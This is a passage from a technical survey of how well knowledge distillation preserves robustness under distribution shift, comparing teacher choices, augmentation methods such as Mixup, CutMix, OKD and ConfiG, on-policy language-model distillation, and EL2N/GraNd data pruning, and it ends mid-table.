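Here $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, $f$ gives the network's logits and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty. The number $w$ multiplies all the logits, so raising it makes the network more confident. If the derivative at $w = 1$ is not zero, a different level of confidence would lower the loss in that environment.

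In ColorMNIST, colour agrees with the label for 80% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other. The best single confidence level for a classifier that uses only colour is therefore 85%, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second, and the derivatives are 0.087 and −0.087. A classifier that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in both environments, so at 75% confidence both derivatives are zero. Its average loss is higher than the colour classifier's (0.56 against 0.42), but its loss plus the penalty is lower once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

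Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 teacher in this way. On ColorMNIST, using this teacher raised the vanilla student's accuracy only from 10.28% to 11.38%. They conclude that the teacher's robustness limits the student's. But in their main comparison, the vanilla student of an ordinary teacher scored 12.86%. This baseline appears equivalent to the one that scored 10.28%, yet the gap between them is larger than the gain from the invariant teacher.

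The experiment also never tested a robust teacher. The invariant teacher scored only 26.58%, far worse than guessing, so it still relied mostly on colour. On OfficeHome, the invariant teacher improved its student from 64.75% to 64.91%. OfficeHome has almost no correlation shift, so a larger gain was unlikely. Adding the penalty to the student's own loss during distillation made no useful difference on either dataset.

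Even a teacher that ignores the shortcut may not be enough. Chormai and colleagues' bird classifiers ignored it, but students that copied only their outputs still performed poorly.

### Debiased teachers in five sizes

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) tested many more combinations, using ordinary training and eight debiasing methods, which are meant to make a model rely less on shortcuts. One text method first trains a model that sees only the second sentence of each MNLI pair. That sentence alone should not be enough to tell whether it follows from the first, so the examples this model gets right probably contain a shortcut, and the main model learns less from them. One image method retrains only the last layer of a trained network, on data in which every group is equally common.

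They applied these methods to two families of text models (BERT and T5) and two of image models (ResNet and vision transformers), in five sizes each. The ResNets, for example, had 18 to 152 layers. For each method and pair of sizes, they compared the teacher, the distilled student and a small model trained with the same method but no teacher. The shifted text data were HANS and PAWS. PAWS is a set of question pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. For images, they measured accuracy on the worst group in CelebA and in Waterbirds, where the background is a shortcut for the type of bird.

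The average gap between teacher and student was 5.1 points on familiar data and 7.3 on shifted data. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* also reports a larger gap on shifted data for its language models. Distillation improved the small models on familiar data, but on shifted data distilled and undistilled models differed by only 0.7 points on average.

Larger teachers did not reliably help, and the clearest example is the smallest image networks. On the worst group, these networks scored 1.6 points lower with distillation than without it when the teacher was one size larger, and 3.3, 7.5 and 1.9 points lower with successively larger teachers. On familiar images, distillation typically improved the same networks by about two points, so a developer who looked only at familiar data would have chosen distillation and ended up with a less robust student.

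Cheng and colleagues propose two reasons. A small student may be unable to represent what a much larger teacher has learned, and combining a distillation loss with a debiasing method may make training harder. In text models, the smallest students agreed less with their teachers as the teachers got larger, which fits either explanation.

Teachers and students of similar size had the smallest accuracy gaps. This is partly inevitable, because networks of similar size tend to have similar accuracy with or without distillation. A developer could also shrink the gap by choosing a worse teacher, without improving the student. It is more useful to keep the student fixed and compare how accurate it becomes with different teachers. In the example above, small teachers did the least harm overall, but the largest teacher did less harm than the second largest.

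Cheng and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Better data. For text, they trained teachers and students on examples that an earlier method had generated and filtered to weaken shortcuts. For images, they used data with equally common groups.
- Distillation in size steps. A ResNet-152 teaches a ResNet-101, which teaches a ResNet-50, and so on down to the size the developer needs.
- Starting from teacher weights. The student begins with a copy of the teacher's first few layers instead of its own starting weights.

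| Method | Gap on familiar data (points) | Gap on shifted data (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Distillation in size steps | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Starting from teacher weights | 4.7 | 6.5 |

Better data reduced both gaps the most, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the new text data changed the teachers as well as the students. Balancing the groups also requires knowing what the shortcut is. Distillation in size steps doesn't require this knowledge, and it reduced the gap on shifted data by about three quarters as much as better data did, but it requires training every network in between. Copying layers takes little compute but helped least, and it only works if the layers have compatible shapes.

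The paper's headline improvements of 4.5, 2.8 and 1.2 points are in a third measure, the "spurious gap", defined as familiar accuracy minus shifted accuracy. The difference between teacher and student in this gap should equal the difference between the two columns above. The printed values are close to the sum of the two columns, so the columns are safer to use.

### Teachers trained on much broader data

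All of these teachers learned the task from the same limited data as their students, or from similar data. Developers can instead start from a model such as CLIP, which learned to match web images with their captions, or one of the DINO models, which learned from very large collections of unlabelled images. *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2023), an early argument for such teachers, found that a large difference in capacity between teacher and student could limit the student's gains on familiar data. However, robust teachers improved the student's accuracy on shifted data even when all the distillation images were familiar.

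These models are strong on new styles. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained linear classifiers on their features and reported average PACS accuracies of 95.0% for a medium-sized CLIP model and 96.1% for a large DINOv2. The smallest DINOv2 reached 87.6%, compared with 82.6% for ShiftKD's ResNet-50 teacher, which has slightly more parameters. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different procedures and the large models were probably trained on more drawings.

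The small DINOv2 models are themselves students, distilled from a larger model instead of trained from scratch. *DINOv2* (2023) reports that, on all 12 benchmarks, a large distilled student beat an identical network trained from scratch. *DINOv3* (2025) shows how much robustness students of different sizes retain when distilled from a teacher with 7 billion parameters. ImageNet-R consists of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ObjectNet consists of photographs of objects at odd angles and in unusual places.

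| Student | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet, familiar (%) | ImageNet-R, shifted (%) | ObjectNet, shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22 | 87.0 | 60.4 | 50.9 |
| ViT-S+ | 29 | 88.0 | 68.8 | 54.6 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 89.3 | 76.7 | 64.1 |
| ViT-L | 300 | 90.2 | 88.1 | 74.8 |
| ViT-H+ | 840 | 90.3 | 90.0 | 78.6 |

The largest student performs about as well as the teacher. The smallest is only 3.3 points behind the largest on familiar images, but 29.6 points behind on ImageNet-R and 27.7 on ObjectNet. Testing on familiar images therefore misses most of the accuracy lost by choosing a small student. Adding just 7 million parameters to the smallest student raises its accuracy on ImageNet-R by 8.4 points, so the extra parameters are probably worth including if the device has room for them.

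Small students can still gain a lot from such a teacher. *DINOv3* also compares distilled ConvNeXt networks with the same architectures trained on the labels of ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet. At the standard resolution, the largest distilled network scored 0.7 points lower than its label-trained counterpart on familiar images, but 22.9 points higher on ImageNet-R (81.3% against 58.4%) and 4.3 points higher on ObjectNet. The distilled networks were also trained on far more images, so the teacher may not account for all of the improvement.

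According to *Lightweight Distillation of SAM 3 and DINOv3 for Edge-Deployable Individual-Level Livestock Monitoring* (2026), the smallest DINOv3 student was trained on the same collection of about 1.7 billion images as its teacher. The makers of a phone app are unlikely to have a comparable dataset. *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* covers the opposite extreme, where a CLIP teacher is distilled using a few hundred biased images.

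In its CelebA-HQ experiment, the task was to tell men from women, and all the women in the 500 training images were young and blond while all the men were old and not blond. In the BAR experiment, the task was to recognise six activities, each of which appeared in different places in training and testing. The study ran both experiments with a strong teacher and a weaker one:

| Dataset and measure | Strong teacher (%) | Its student (%) | Weaker teacher (%) | Its student (%) |
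|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, worst group | 91.9 | 53.4 | 75.7 | 38.4 |
| BAR, average | 95.7 | 37.7 | 59.6 | 36.7 |

On CelebA-HQ, a teacher that was 16 points better produced a student that was 15 points better, though the students' scores varied considerably between runs. On BAR, a teacher that was 36 points better improved the student by only about one point, which is within the variation between runs. In a third experiment, where the background was a shortcut for the type of bird, the strong teacher scored 93.8% on the worst group, but its student scored only 13.0%.

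In the face and bird experiments, at least 94% of the test images on which the strong teacher and its student disagreed came from groups absent from the training data. The student had learned to imitate its teacher on the kinds of image in its training data, but a better teacher could not make up for the missing kinds. Adding artificial images chosen to expose the disagreements raised the student's worst-group accuracy on CelebA-HQ from 53.4% to 88.2%.

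Among these broadly trained models, the strongest is not always the best teacher. Tuchinda, Pengpun and colleagues (*When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students*, 2025) distilled five CLIP-style teachers into four small students, using 12 million captioned images. Students gained little from larger teachers, and not consistently. The average gap between teacher and student grew from 3.7 points with a medium-sized CLIP teacher to 8.4 with the largest teacher. They tested on ImageNet and on questions about images, not specifically on distribution shift.

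*Simple yet Effective Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation from Vision-Language Models via Dual-Head Optimization* (2025) tests students on shifted versions of ImageNet. Those taught by a large CLIP model did better than those taught by an even larger model, although the larger teacher was more robust. The paper attributes this to training background, because the students had started from the same CLIP family as the smaller teacher. This is plausible, but the teachers also differ in size, which could explain the result too.

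Accuracy under shift may also depend on what the student copies. In *CLIP-RD* (2026), copying a CLIP teacher's relations between examples raised accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet by 1.1 to 2.0 points over an existing CLIP distillation method.

### A parallel from adversarial robustness

Research on adversarial attacks helps explain in more detail why strong teachers can fail. An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to an image so that a network misclassifies it. In adversarial distillation, the student trains on attacked images and learns to match the outputs of a teacher that resists attacks. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) distilled several such teachers into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The last column shows how often an attack designed for the student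 also worked on the teacher.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy under attack (%) | Student's accuracy under attack (%) | Attacks that also worked on the teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 73.7 | 44.1 | 20 |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 68 |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.4 | 41.1 | 15 |
| WRN-34-10 | 56.9 | 52.2 | 98 |

The least robust teacher has the most robust student. The smallest teacher, WRN-28-10, has the worst student, so size does not explain the result. Lee and Chung found that the two unsuccessful teachers gave very confident answers even for images that fooled the student. These teachers' students then overfitted, and their accuracy under attack fell by 5 to 7 points between its peak and the end of training. When Lee and Chung made a successful teacher more confident by mixing the true labels into its outputs, its student became less stable.

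This fits the account in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, in which a confident teacher makes the student memorise noise in images that the student cannot learn. An uncertain teacher avoids this because the student can match its predictions by being equally uncertain.

To find images that a network cannot learn to classify robustly, the paper trained 60 models of each architecture on CIFAR-10 and counted how many of the 50,000 training images all 60 misclassified under attack. There were 8,979 for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WRN-34-10. A large teacher can be confident and correct about thousands of images that are too hard for a small student. The paper recommends choosing a teacher that is unsure about these images.

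This rule may not apply to the phone app, because adversarial attacks target a particular network's weaknesses and children's drawings don't. The app's developers could still test the rule with little effort by finding the training images that the small network keeps getting wrong and comparing each candidate teacher's confidence on them.

### How to choose

A developer should first test the candidate teachers on shifted data. The makers of the phone app could label a few hundred drawings and keep them separate from the final test images. They should also test the small network, trained without a teacher, on the same drawings. A teacher that is not clearly better than this network probably has little robustness to pass on, even if it does well on photographs.

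Among the teachers that pass, the developers can start with one not much larger than the student, preferably with similar pretraining. They can then try a larger teacher and keep it only if the student gets better at recognising drawings. If the larger teacher is far more robust but its student is not, they can insert a network of intermediate size between the teacher and the student. They should also compare a few student architectures that fit on the phone, because parameter count poorly predicted the gain on PACS.

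If very different teachers all produce equally poor students, as on BAR, the problem is more likely the distillation images than the teacher, so developers should change the images before looking for another teacher.

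## Augmenting the training inputs

The phone app's developers have no drawings to train on, but they can alter their photographs, a technique called data augmentation. This could reduce the effect of a diversity shift by making the training images more varied, or of a correlation shift by making a shortcut less predictive of the label. In distillation, developers also have to decide whether to train the student on a human label for the altered image, the teacher's answer, or both.

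### What the methods change

The simplest augmentations are random crops, which enlarge part of an image to full size, and flips, which mirror the image left to right. RandAugment picks operations, such as rotating the image or changing its colours, at random from a fixed list. It has two settings, the number of operations and their strength. AutoAugment uses reinforcement learning to search for combinations of such operations that work well on a particular dataset.

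Mixup blends two training images, $x_i$ and $x_j$, pixel by pixel, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.7, mixing an image of a dog with one of a guitar produces a faint guitar over a clearer dog, labeled 70% dog and 30% guitar. CutMix instead pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and divides the label in proportion to area. DomainMix mixes images from different domains.

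MixStyle works on the feature maps inside the network. It treats each map's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as a description of the image's style, and replaces them with a blend of two images' values:

$$\tilde{f}_i = \big(\lambda\sigma_i + (1-\lambda)\sigma_j\big)\,\frac{f_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} + \lambda\mu_i + (1-\lambda)\mu_j$$

If image $i$ is a photograph and image $j$ is a painting, the result keeps the arrangement of the photograph's features but takes on some of the painting's style. The last method, Gaussian noise, adds a random number to every pixel.

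The table suggests what each method could do for the phone app.

| Method | New styles, such as drawings | Shortcuts, such as the background |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | Little, because a cropped photograph is still a photograph | Crops sometimes remove most of the background |
| RandAugment and AutoAugment | Colour changes make colour and shading less reliable as cues | They can weaken a colour shortcut but leave the background in place |
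| Mixup | Images become more varied, but not more like drawings | Possibly nothing, because the backgrounds blend along with the labels |
| CutMix | The student has to recognise partly hidden objects | It can place an animal in front of another animal's background |
| MixStyle | It combines the styles in the training data but cannot supply a missing one | It helps only if the shortcut is part of the style |
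| Noise | It hides fine texture | Little |

The toy example with dogs and horses shows how Mixup and CutMix differ. An indoor dog has shape 1 and background 3, and an outdoor horse has −1 and −3. Mixup with $\lambda$ at 0.75 blends them into an image with shape 0.5 and background 1.5. The teacher's output is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, and the background-reliant student's output is $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 1.5 = 1$. The outputs are still equal, so the blended image does not correct the student. If CutMix placed the dog neatly on the outdoor background, it would create the earlier dog in a field, for which the two networks give different outputs, and the loss would penalise the difference. In practice, the rectangle CutMix cuts seldom separates an animal from its surroundings so cleanly.

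### Augmentation in ShiftKD

Zhang and colleagues tested these methods with vanilla distillation from ResNet-50 to ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy on shifted data. The last column is calculated from the first four.

| Augmentation | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | CelebA-Blond | ColorMNIST | Average without ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (vanilla) | 81.12 | 65.44 | 37.50 | 84.55 | 12.86 | 67.2 |
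| Crops and flips | 83.24 | 67.31 | 36.80 | 84.48 | 13.73 | 68.0 |
| AutoAugment | 83.56 | 67.44 | 36.73 | 85.15 | 13.73 | 68.2 |
| RandAugment | 83.00 | 67.26 | 37.11 | 85.27 | 13.73 | 68.2 |
| Mixup | 80.07 | 65.74 | 39.39 | 85.43 | 11.73 | 67.7 |
| CutMix | 78.70 | 65.07 | 38.00 | 85.54 | 11.83 | 66.8 |
| DomainMix | 79.61 | 65.43 | 34.84 | 85.17 | 11.24 | 66.3 |
| MixStyle | 80.63 | 65.90 | 37.50 | 85.38 | 13.73 | 67.4 |
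| Gaussian noise | 66.78 | 52.74 | 18.84 | 76.38 | 10.37 | 53.7 |

Plain crops and flips account for 2.1 of AutoAugment's 2.4-point gain on PACS and 1.9 of its 2.0-point gain on OfficeHome. The student's 83.24% on PACS is slightly above its teacher's 82.59%. No alternative distillation loss gained more than a point over vanilla on either dataset, so developers should try crops and flips before a more complicated loss. The vanilla scores match those in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of losses, which suggests that they ran that comparison without augmentation. Augmentation might change the ranking of the losses.

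Crops and flips probably help by making it harder for the student to memorise its training images, since they do not make a photograph look any more like a sketch. This would fit the results on DomainNet, which has about 60 times as many images as PACS and so gives a student less opportunity to memorise them. On DomainNet, crops and flips lower the student's score by 0.7 points and AutoAugment lowers it by 0.8, while Mixup raises it by 1.9. These differences are far larger than the variation between seeds, but Zhang and colleagues do not explain why Mixup does so well there.

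They also suggest that mixing methods such as CutMix suit correlation shift better than random operations do. The evidence for this is thin. On CelebA-Blond, CutMix leads AutoAugment by 0.4 points, which is less than the standard deviation of CutMix's score (0.7). On ColorMNIST, all three methods that mix images score below vanilla.

Crops and flips, AutoAugment, RandAugment and MixStyle all have the same ColorMNIST score, 13.73 ± 0.60. Separate training runs with different augmentations would almost never produce the same mean and standard deviation, and the paper does not explain the match. MixStyle's DomainNet score, 37.50 ± 0.02, is also identical to vanilla's. ColorMNIST images have two colour channels instead of the usual three, so the code may have skipped some operations, making the four methods' runs identical. A copying error is equally possible. The apparent gain of 0.9 points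 over vanilla is therefore not evidence that any of the four methods works, and 13.73% is still close to what colour alone would give.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that augmentation and distillation each help under distribution shift but help less in combination. Testing this also requires scores for undistilled students trained with the same augmentations, which their table does not include.

### Matching the teacher on disrupted images

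Zhou and colleagues use augmented images differently. Their method, out-of-distribution knowledge distillation (OKD), keeps the vanilla loss on the original image $x$ and adds a term for a disrupted version $A(x)$:

$$L_{\text{OKD}} = L(x) + \alpha\, D\big(A(x)\big)$$

Here $L(x)$ is the vanilla loss and $D(A(x))$ is the divergence between the teacher's and student's outputs for the disrupted image. The new term has a weight of 0.9, the same as the original teacher term. It uses no human label, so the disrupted image need not belong to any class. Training takes more computation because both networks process the extra images, but the finished student is no larger or slower.

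The results are on shifted data. The image student is MobileNetV3-Small, and the speech student is a smaller network with 0.2 million parameters.

| Method | DOSCO-2k | PACS | OfficeHome | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 42.9 | 72.3 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| No distillation, MixStyle | 44.1 | 73.0 | 53.9 | – |
| Vanilla distillation | 47.4 | 73.6 | 56.2 | 64.8 |
| Vanilla, with disrupted inputs in the label term | 48.7 | – | – | 65.6 |
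| OKD | 50.5 | 76.8 | 59.8 | 67.1 |
| Teacher | 60.2 | 82.1 | 64.9 | 91.0 |

OKD beat vanilla distillation on all seven image collections in DOSCO-2k, by 2.0 to 4.2 points. In the control in the fourth row, Zhou and colleagues used the disrupted inputs only for the label loss and computed the teacher term on the originals. The control gained 1.3 points on DOSCO-2k, compared with 3.1 for OKD. More than half of OKD's gain therefore depended on the teacher's outputs for the disrupted images.

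Whether a disruption is useful depends on the type of data as well as on the method. For images, the best disruption was a blend of a Mixup image and a CutMix image, which can contain parts of three photographs. Neither Gaussian noise nor small changes designed to confuse the network improved on vanilla distillation. For speech, however, noise raised accuracy from 64.8% to 66.7%, and silencing short stretches of the recording did slightly better.

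Too much disruption can reduce accuracy. In one test, Zhou and colleagues cut images into patches and shuffled them. With 4 patches, accuracy on DOSCO-2k was 48.3%, slightly above the 47.4% of vanilla distillation. With 16 it fell to 46.9%, and with 64 to 40.5%, which is worse than no distillation. Taking the extra images from a different dataset also did worse than vanilla distillation. A teacher trained only to classify aircraft produces arbitrary outputs for a photograph of a cat, and a student may waste capacity imitating them.

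Images from elsewhere can still be useful if a developer chooses them carefully. Tang and colleagues use the combined predictions of teacher and student to select suitable images from the web. They also perturb these images and train the student to represent the original and perturbed versions similarly. They aim for good performance on data like the teacher's own, so their results do not show whether the approach would help with drawings.

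### Why CutMix and Mixup help in one study and hurt in another

On PACS, CutMix lowered the score of Zhang and colleagues' student by 2.4 points and Mixup lowered it by 1.1, but combining the two raised the score of Zhou and colleagues' student by 3.2 points. Because both studies used PACS, the choice of dataset can't fully explain the difference.

A third study, *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, by Popp, Laube and colleagues, provides a useful comparison. Its students learn only from the outputs of a CLIP teacher. The three studies differ in several ways:

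| | Zhang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Popp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels for mixed images | Yes, blended | No | No |
| Separate loss on clean images | No | Yes | No |
| Student | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV3-Small | ViT-Tiny |
| Effect of mixing | Harmful on PACS, mixed elsewhere | Helpful on all image datasets | Helpful on all three datasets |

The labels are the most likely cause of the conflict. If CutMix covers 40% of a dog photograph with a rectangle from a guitar photograph, the blended label is 40% guitar even when the rectangle shows only the wall behind the guitar. A teacher given the mixed image can still predict "dog". Zhang and colleagues' loss trains the student to fit both the misleading label and the teacher's prediction. For mixed images, OKD uses only the teacher's prediction.

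Zhou and colleagues' student also continued to train on every clean image, which might have protected it from strange inputs. Popp and colleagues' results suggest that this clean-image training is not essential. On SpuCo Birds, where the background is a shortcut for the type of bird, adding Mixup to crops and flips without a separate clean-image loss raised accuracy on the worst group from 17.6% to 37.2%. CutMix raised it to 36.6%. On BAR, average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 61.7% with Mixup and to 58.2% with CutMix.

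Mixup performs much better on birds than the toy example suggests. Real networks do not respond to blended images in proportion to the blend. If the teacher's output depends on which bird remains recognisable, a student that averages the two backgrounds can't reproduce it.

The choice of student may matter too. Zhang and colleagues' vanilla student was already close to its teacher on PACS, while Zhou and colleagues' was much further behind and had more to gain from imitating its teacher more closely. Blended labels are also not always harmful, since Mixup helped Zhang and colleagues' student on DomainNet.

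None of the three studies changed these factors one at a time. A researcher could do so by training the same ResNet-18 on PACS with Mixup and CutMix, once with blended labels and once with only the teacher's outputs, then repeating both with the clean-image loss added. Until someone does this, the phone app's developers would probably be safest using mixed images as OKD does, which keeps the loss on the original photographs and uses only the teacher's outputs for the mixed ones.

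### Generating images on which teacher and student disagree

Mixup and CutMix alter images without regard to what the student gets wrong. Popp and colleagues look for its errors directly. Their method, ConfiG, uses a diffusion model to generate images that the teacher classifies confidently and the student does not. Nobody has to know in advance what the shortcut is. It works as follows:

1. Distil a first student on the real images. It will pick up whatever shortcuts they contain.
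2. Take a real image and find the internal code from which the diffusion model can reproduce it.
3. Choose another class at random and edit the image towards it, for example from a woman to a man.
4. Adjust the code, and the text signal that guides the diffusion model, to increase the teacher's confidence in the new class and reduce the student's.
5. Distil a new student, replacing each real image with a generated one half of the time.

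If $t_y$ and $s_y$ are the teacher's and the first student's probabilities for the new class $y$, step 4 minimises

$$s_y^2 + (1 - t_y)^2$$

In the CelebA-HQ experiment, the only men in the training photographs were old and not blond. A generated picture of an old man with grey hair might have $t_y = 0.97$ and $s_y = 0.95$, which gives a value of 0.90. Changing him into a young blond man might reduce $s_y$ to 0.10 but $t_y$ only to 0.95, which lowers the value to 0.01. Without the teacher's term, making the student unsure could produce a picture of a woman instead.

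All the students in the table learned from the same strong CLIP teacher. The margins are standard deviations over six runs. BAR has no worst-group score because its test set contains only one group per class.

| Training images | CelebA-HQ, worst group (%) | SpuCo Birds, worst group (%) | BAR, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 53.4 ± 8.1 | 13.0 ± 6.7 | 37.7 ± 3.6 |
| Best of six other diffusion-based methods | 75.7 ± 4.2 | 32.1 ± 2.2 | 59.3 ± 2.3 |
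| ConfiG | 88.2 ± 2.1 | 39.5 ± 4.5 | 58.7 ± 3.8 |
| Real images, with Mixup and stronger crops | 74.4 ± 8.5 | 37.2 ± 1.3 | 61.7 ± 1.7 |
| ConfiG, with Mixup and stronger crops | 90.0 ± 1.4 | 51.6 ± 5.7 | 68.8 ± 1.9 |
| Teacher | 91.9 | 93.8 | 95.7 |

ConfiG is clearly best on CelebA-HQ, where it brings the student within four points of its teacher. On the other datasets, augmenting the real images takes little compute and does about as well as ConfiG, and combining the two works best. Even with both, the student remains 42 points behind the teacher on the worst-performing group of birds.

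The gain does not always depend on the search for disagreement (step 4). On CelebA-HQ, Popp and colleagues reached a worst-group score of 87.0% by editing images towards another class without this step. Step 4 mattered more on BAR, where it raised accuracy from 44.1% to 58.7%. It is also computationally intensive, as one ConfiG image takes roughly as much computation as 28 images from Diff-Mix, a rival method.

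ConfiG needs a teacher that does not share the student's shortcut. On ColorMNIST, where ShiftKD's teacher and student both rely on colour, they would seldom disagree about a recoloured digit, so the search would find few useful images. The diffusion model must also be able to generate the kinds of images missing from the training set. It can probably generate drawings of dogs, but it may not be able to generate images from a rare medical scanner.

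### Language models and their own partial answers

A distilled language model's own output can cause a distribution shift. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In ordinary distillation, the student learns to continue text written by the teacher or by people, but in use it has to continue its own. If each token has a 1% chance of being uncharacteristic of the training text, the chance of writing 200 tokens without such a token is only 13%. After the first one, the student is continuing a kind of text it did not see in training, which makes further errors more likely.

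Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, address this by having the student write the training text. For each prompt $x$, the student produces an answer $y$. The teacher then gives its probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer, and the student learns to match them. If $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ the student's, the loss is

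$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n}),\; q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

where $y_{<n}$ is the part of the answer before token $n$ and $D$ is a divergence. Drawing $y$ from the teacher instead would give distillation on teacher-written text. As in OKD, the student learns the teacher's response to inputs that the original training data lack. Here, though, they are the very inputs the student will meet in use.

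Agarwal and colleagues distilled a language model with 3 billion parameters into students with 77 to 800 million. On summarisation, the on-policy students improved 2.1 times as much over their starting point as students trained with standard distillation. On-policy distillation has since become common. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have used it.

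A student that handles its own partial answers better may still fail on unfamiliar tasks. The most careful comparison is by Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* They distilled 8-billion-parameter models into 1-billion-parameter models, varying the source of the training text (student or teacher), the divergence and the learning rate one at a time. On familiar tasks, the best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. On harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, student-written text was consistently better, but its advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning. *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern for small models that rank search results, where student-written text had a larger advantage under distribution shift than on familiar data.

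On-policy training may do less to preserve a student's existing abilities. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) found that on-policy training greatly reduced forgetting compared with training on written demonstrations. Their teacher is the same model with a demonstration in its prompt. Their comparison changes both the text and the training signal, so it can't isolate the effect of who writes the text. Piskorz and colleagues isolated that effect and found that it made little difference to forgetting. At the lower of their two learning rates, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, they fell by 11 to 14 points regardless of who wrote the text.

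The choice of teacher affects how far the benefits extend beyond the training data. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained students on short English maths problems. Students that shared a base model with their teacher approached its level on Chinese problems, long problems and programming. Teachers from other base models helped mainly on the kind of problem used in training, even when they were stronger.

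Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, show that scores on familiar tasks can be misleading. They distilled Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-8B using three sets of maths problems, one at a time. On familiar problems, the students reached 99.3% of the teacher's average score. On harder competition problems, they scored 3.0 points lower than before distillation, even though the teacher outperformed the original student on them.

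When Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the narrowest training set, grade-school maths, with problems from a broader collection, the new student beat the original on all five benchmarks. The comparison is not exact, because on the hardest problems they now counted a success if any of eight attempts was right, whereas before they had averaged the attempts. The broader collection may also have made the harder problems more familiar to the student. Still, the result is a good reason for developers to use more varied prompts if they can obtain them, since the teacher can grade the student's answers without written solutions.

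## Selecting and weighting training examples

The phone app's developers could also leave their photographs unaltered and change how much the student learns from each one. They could remove some photographs, which is data pruning, or keep them all and give some more weight in the loss. Neither method does much about a style that is missing from the training photographs, such as drawings, but both could weaken a shortcut. If nearly all the dogs in the training photographs are indoors, the developers could remove indoor dogs until the background no longer predicts the label, or count each outdoor dog several times. The right photographs are hard to find when nobody has recorded where each was taken.

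### Scoring examples by difficulty

Most pruning rules give every training example a score and remove the examples with the lowest scores. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed the two scores that ShiftKD tests. EL2N (error L2-norm) is the size of the network's prediction error:

$$\text{EL2N}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|p(x) - y\big\|_2$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities a network gives early in training, and $y$ is the label written as a list, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The expectation is an average over networks that start from different random weights, and Paul and colleagues used ten such networks.

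Suppose a network classifies a clear photograph of a dog and assigns probabilities of 0.90 to dog, 0.08 to horse and 0.02 to guitar. The errors are −0.10, 0.08 and 0.02, and the score is $\sqrt{0.0168} = 0.13$. For a dog half hidden behind a fence, the probabilities might be 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. The errors are −0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, and the score is 1.07. The highest possible score is 1.41, which occurs when the network assigns a probability of 1 to a wrong class.

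GraNd (gradient normed) is the size of the gradient of the loss $\ell$ with respect to the network's weights $w$:

$$\text{GraNd}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_w\, \ell(p(x), y)\big\|_2$$

The size of an example's gradient measures how much the example would change the weights in one training step. Paul and colleagues show that leaving an example out of a step can change how fast the loss falls on any other example by at most a constant times the size of the omitted example's gradient. An example with a small gradient therefore has little influence at that point in training, but one with a large gradient may also have little influence, because gradients can cancel.

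GraNd and EL2N are closely related. The gradient is a sum over classes, in which each class contributes its prediction error times the gradient of its logit. If the logit gradients are about equally large and at right angles to one another, GraNd is proportional to EL2N. EL2N is easier to compute because it needs only the network's outputs.

Paul and colleagues found that removing the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest EL2N scores slightly improved accuracy on familiar test data. Removing the lowest-scoring quarter of CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy by at most about a percentage point. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed much more, probably because the few remaining hard examples left out whole parts of the data. Removing a small number of the hardest examples also helped, especially when some labels were wrong. GraNd is best computed after a few epochs of training. The first version of the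 paper reported that the score worked even before training, but that result came from a software bug, and the corrected version withdraws it.

### Pruning in ShiftKD

Zhang and colleagues kept 75% of the training images, chosen by EL2N, by GraNd or at random, then distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 as before. The table gives accuracy on shifted data. The last column is calculated from the first four.

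| Images removed | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | CelebA-Blond | ColorMNIST | All five | Without ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
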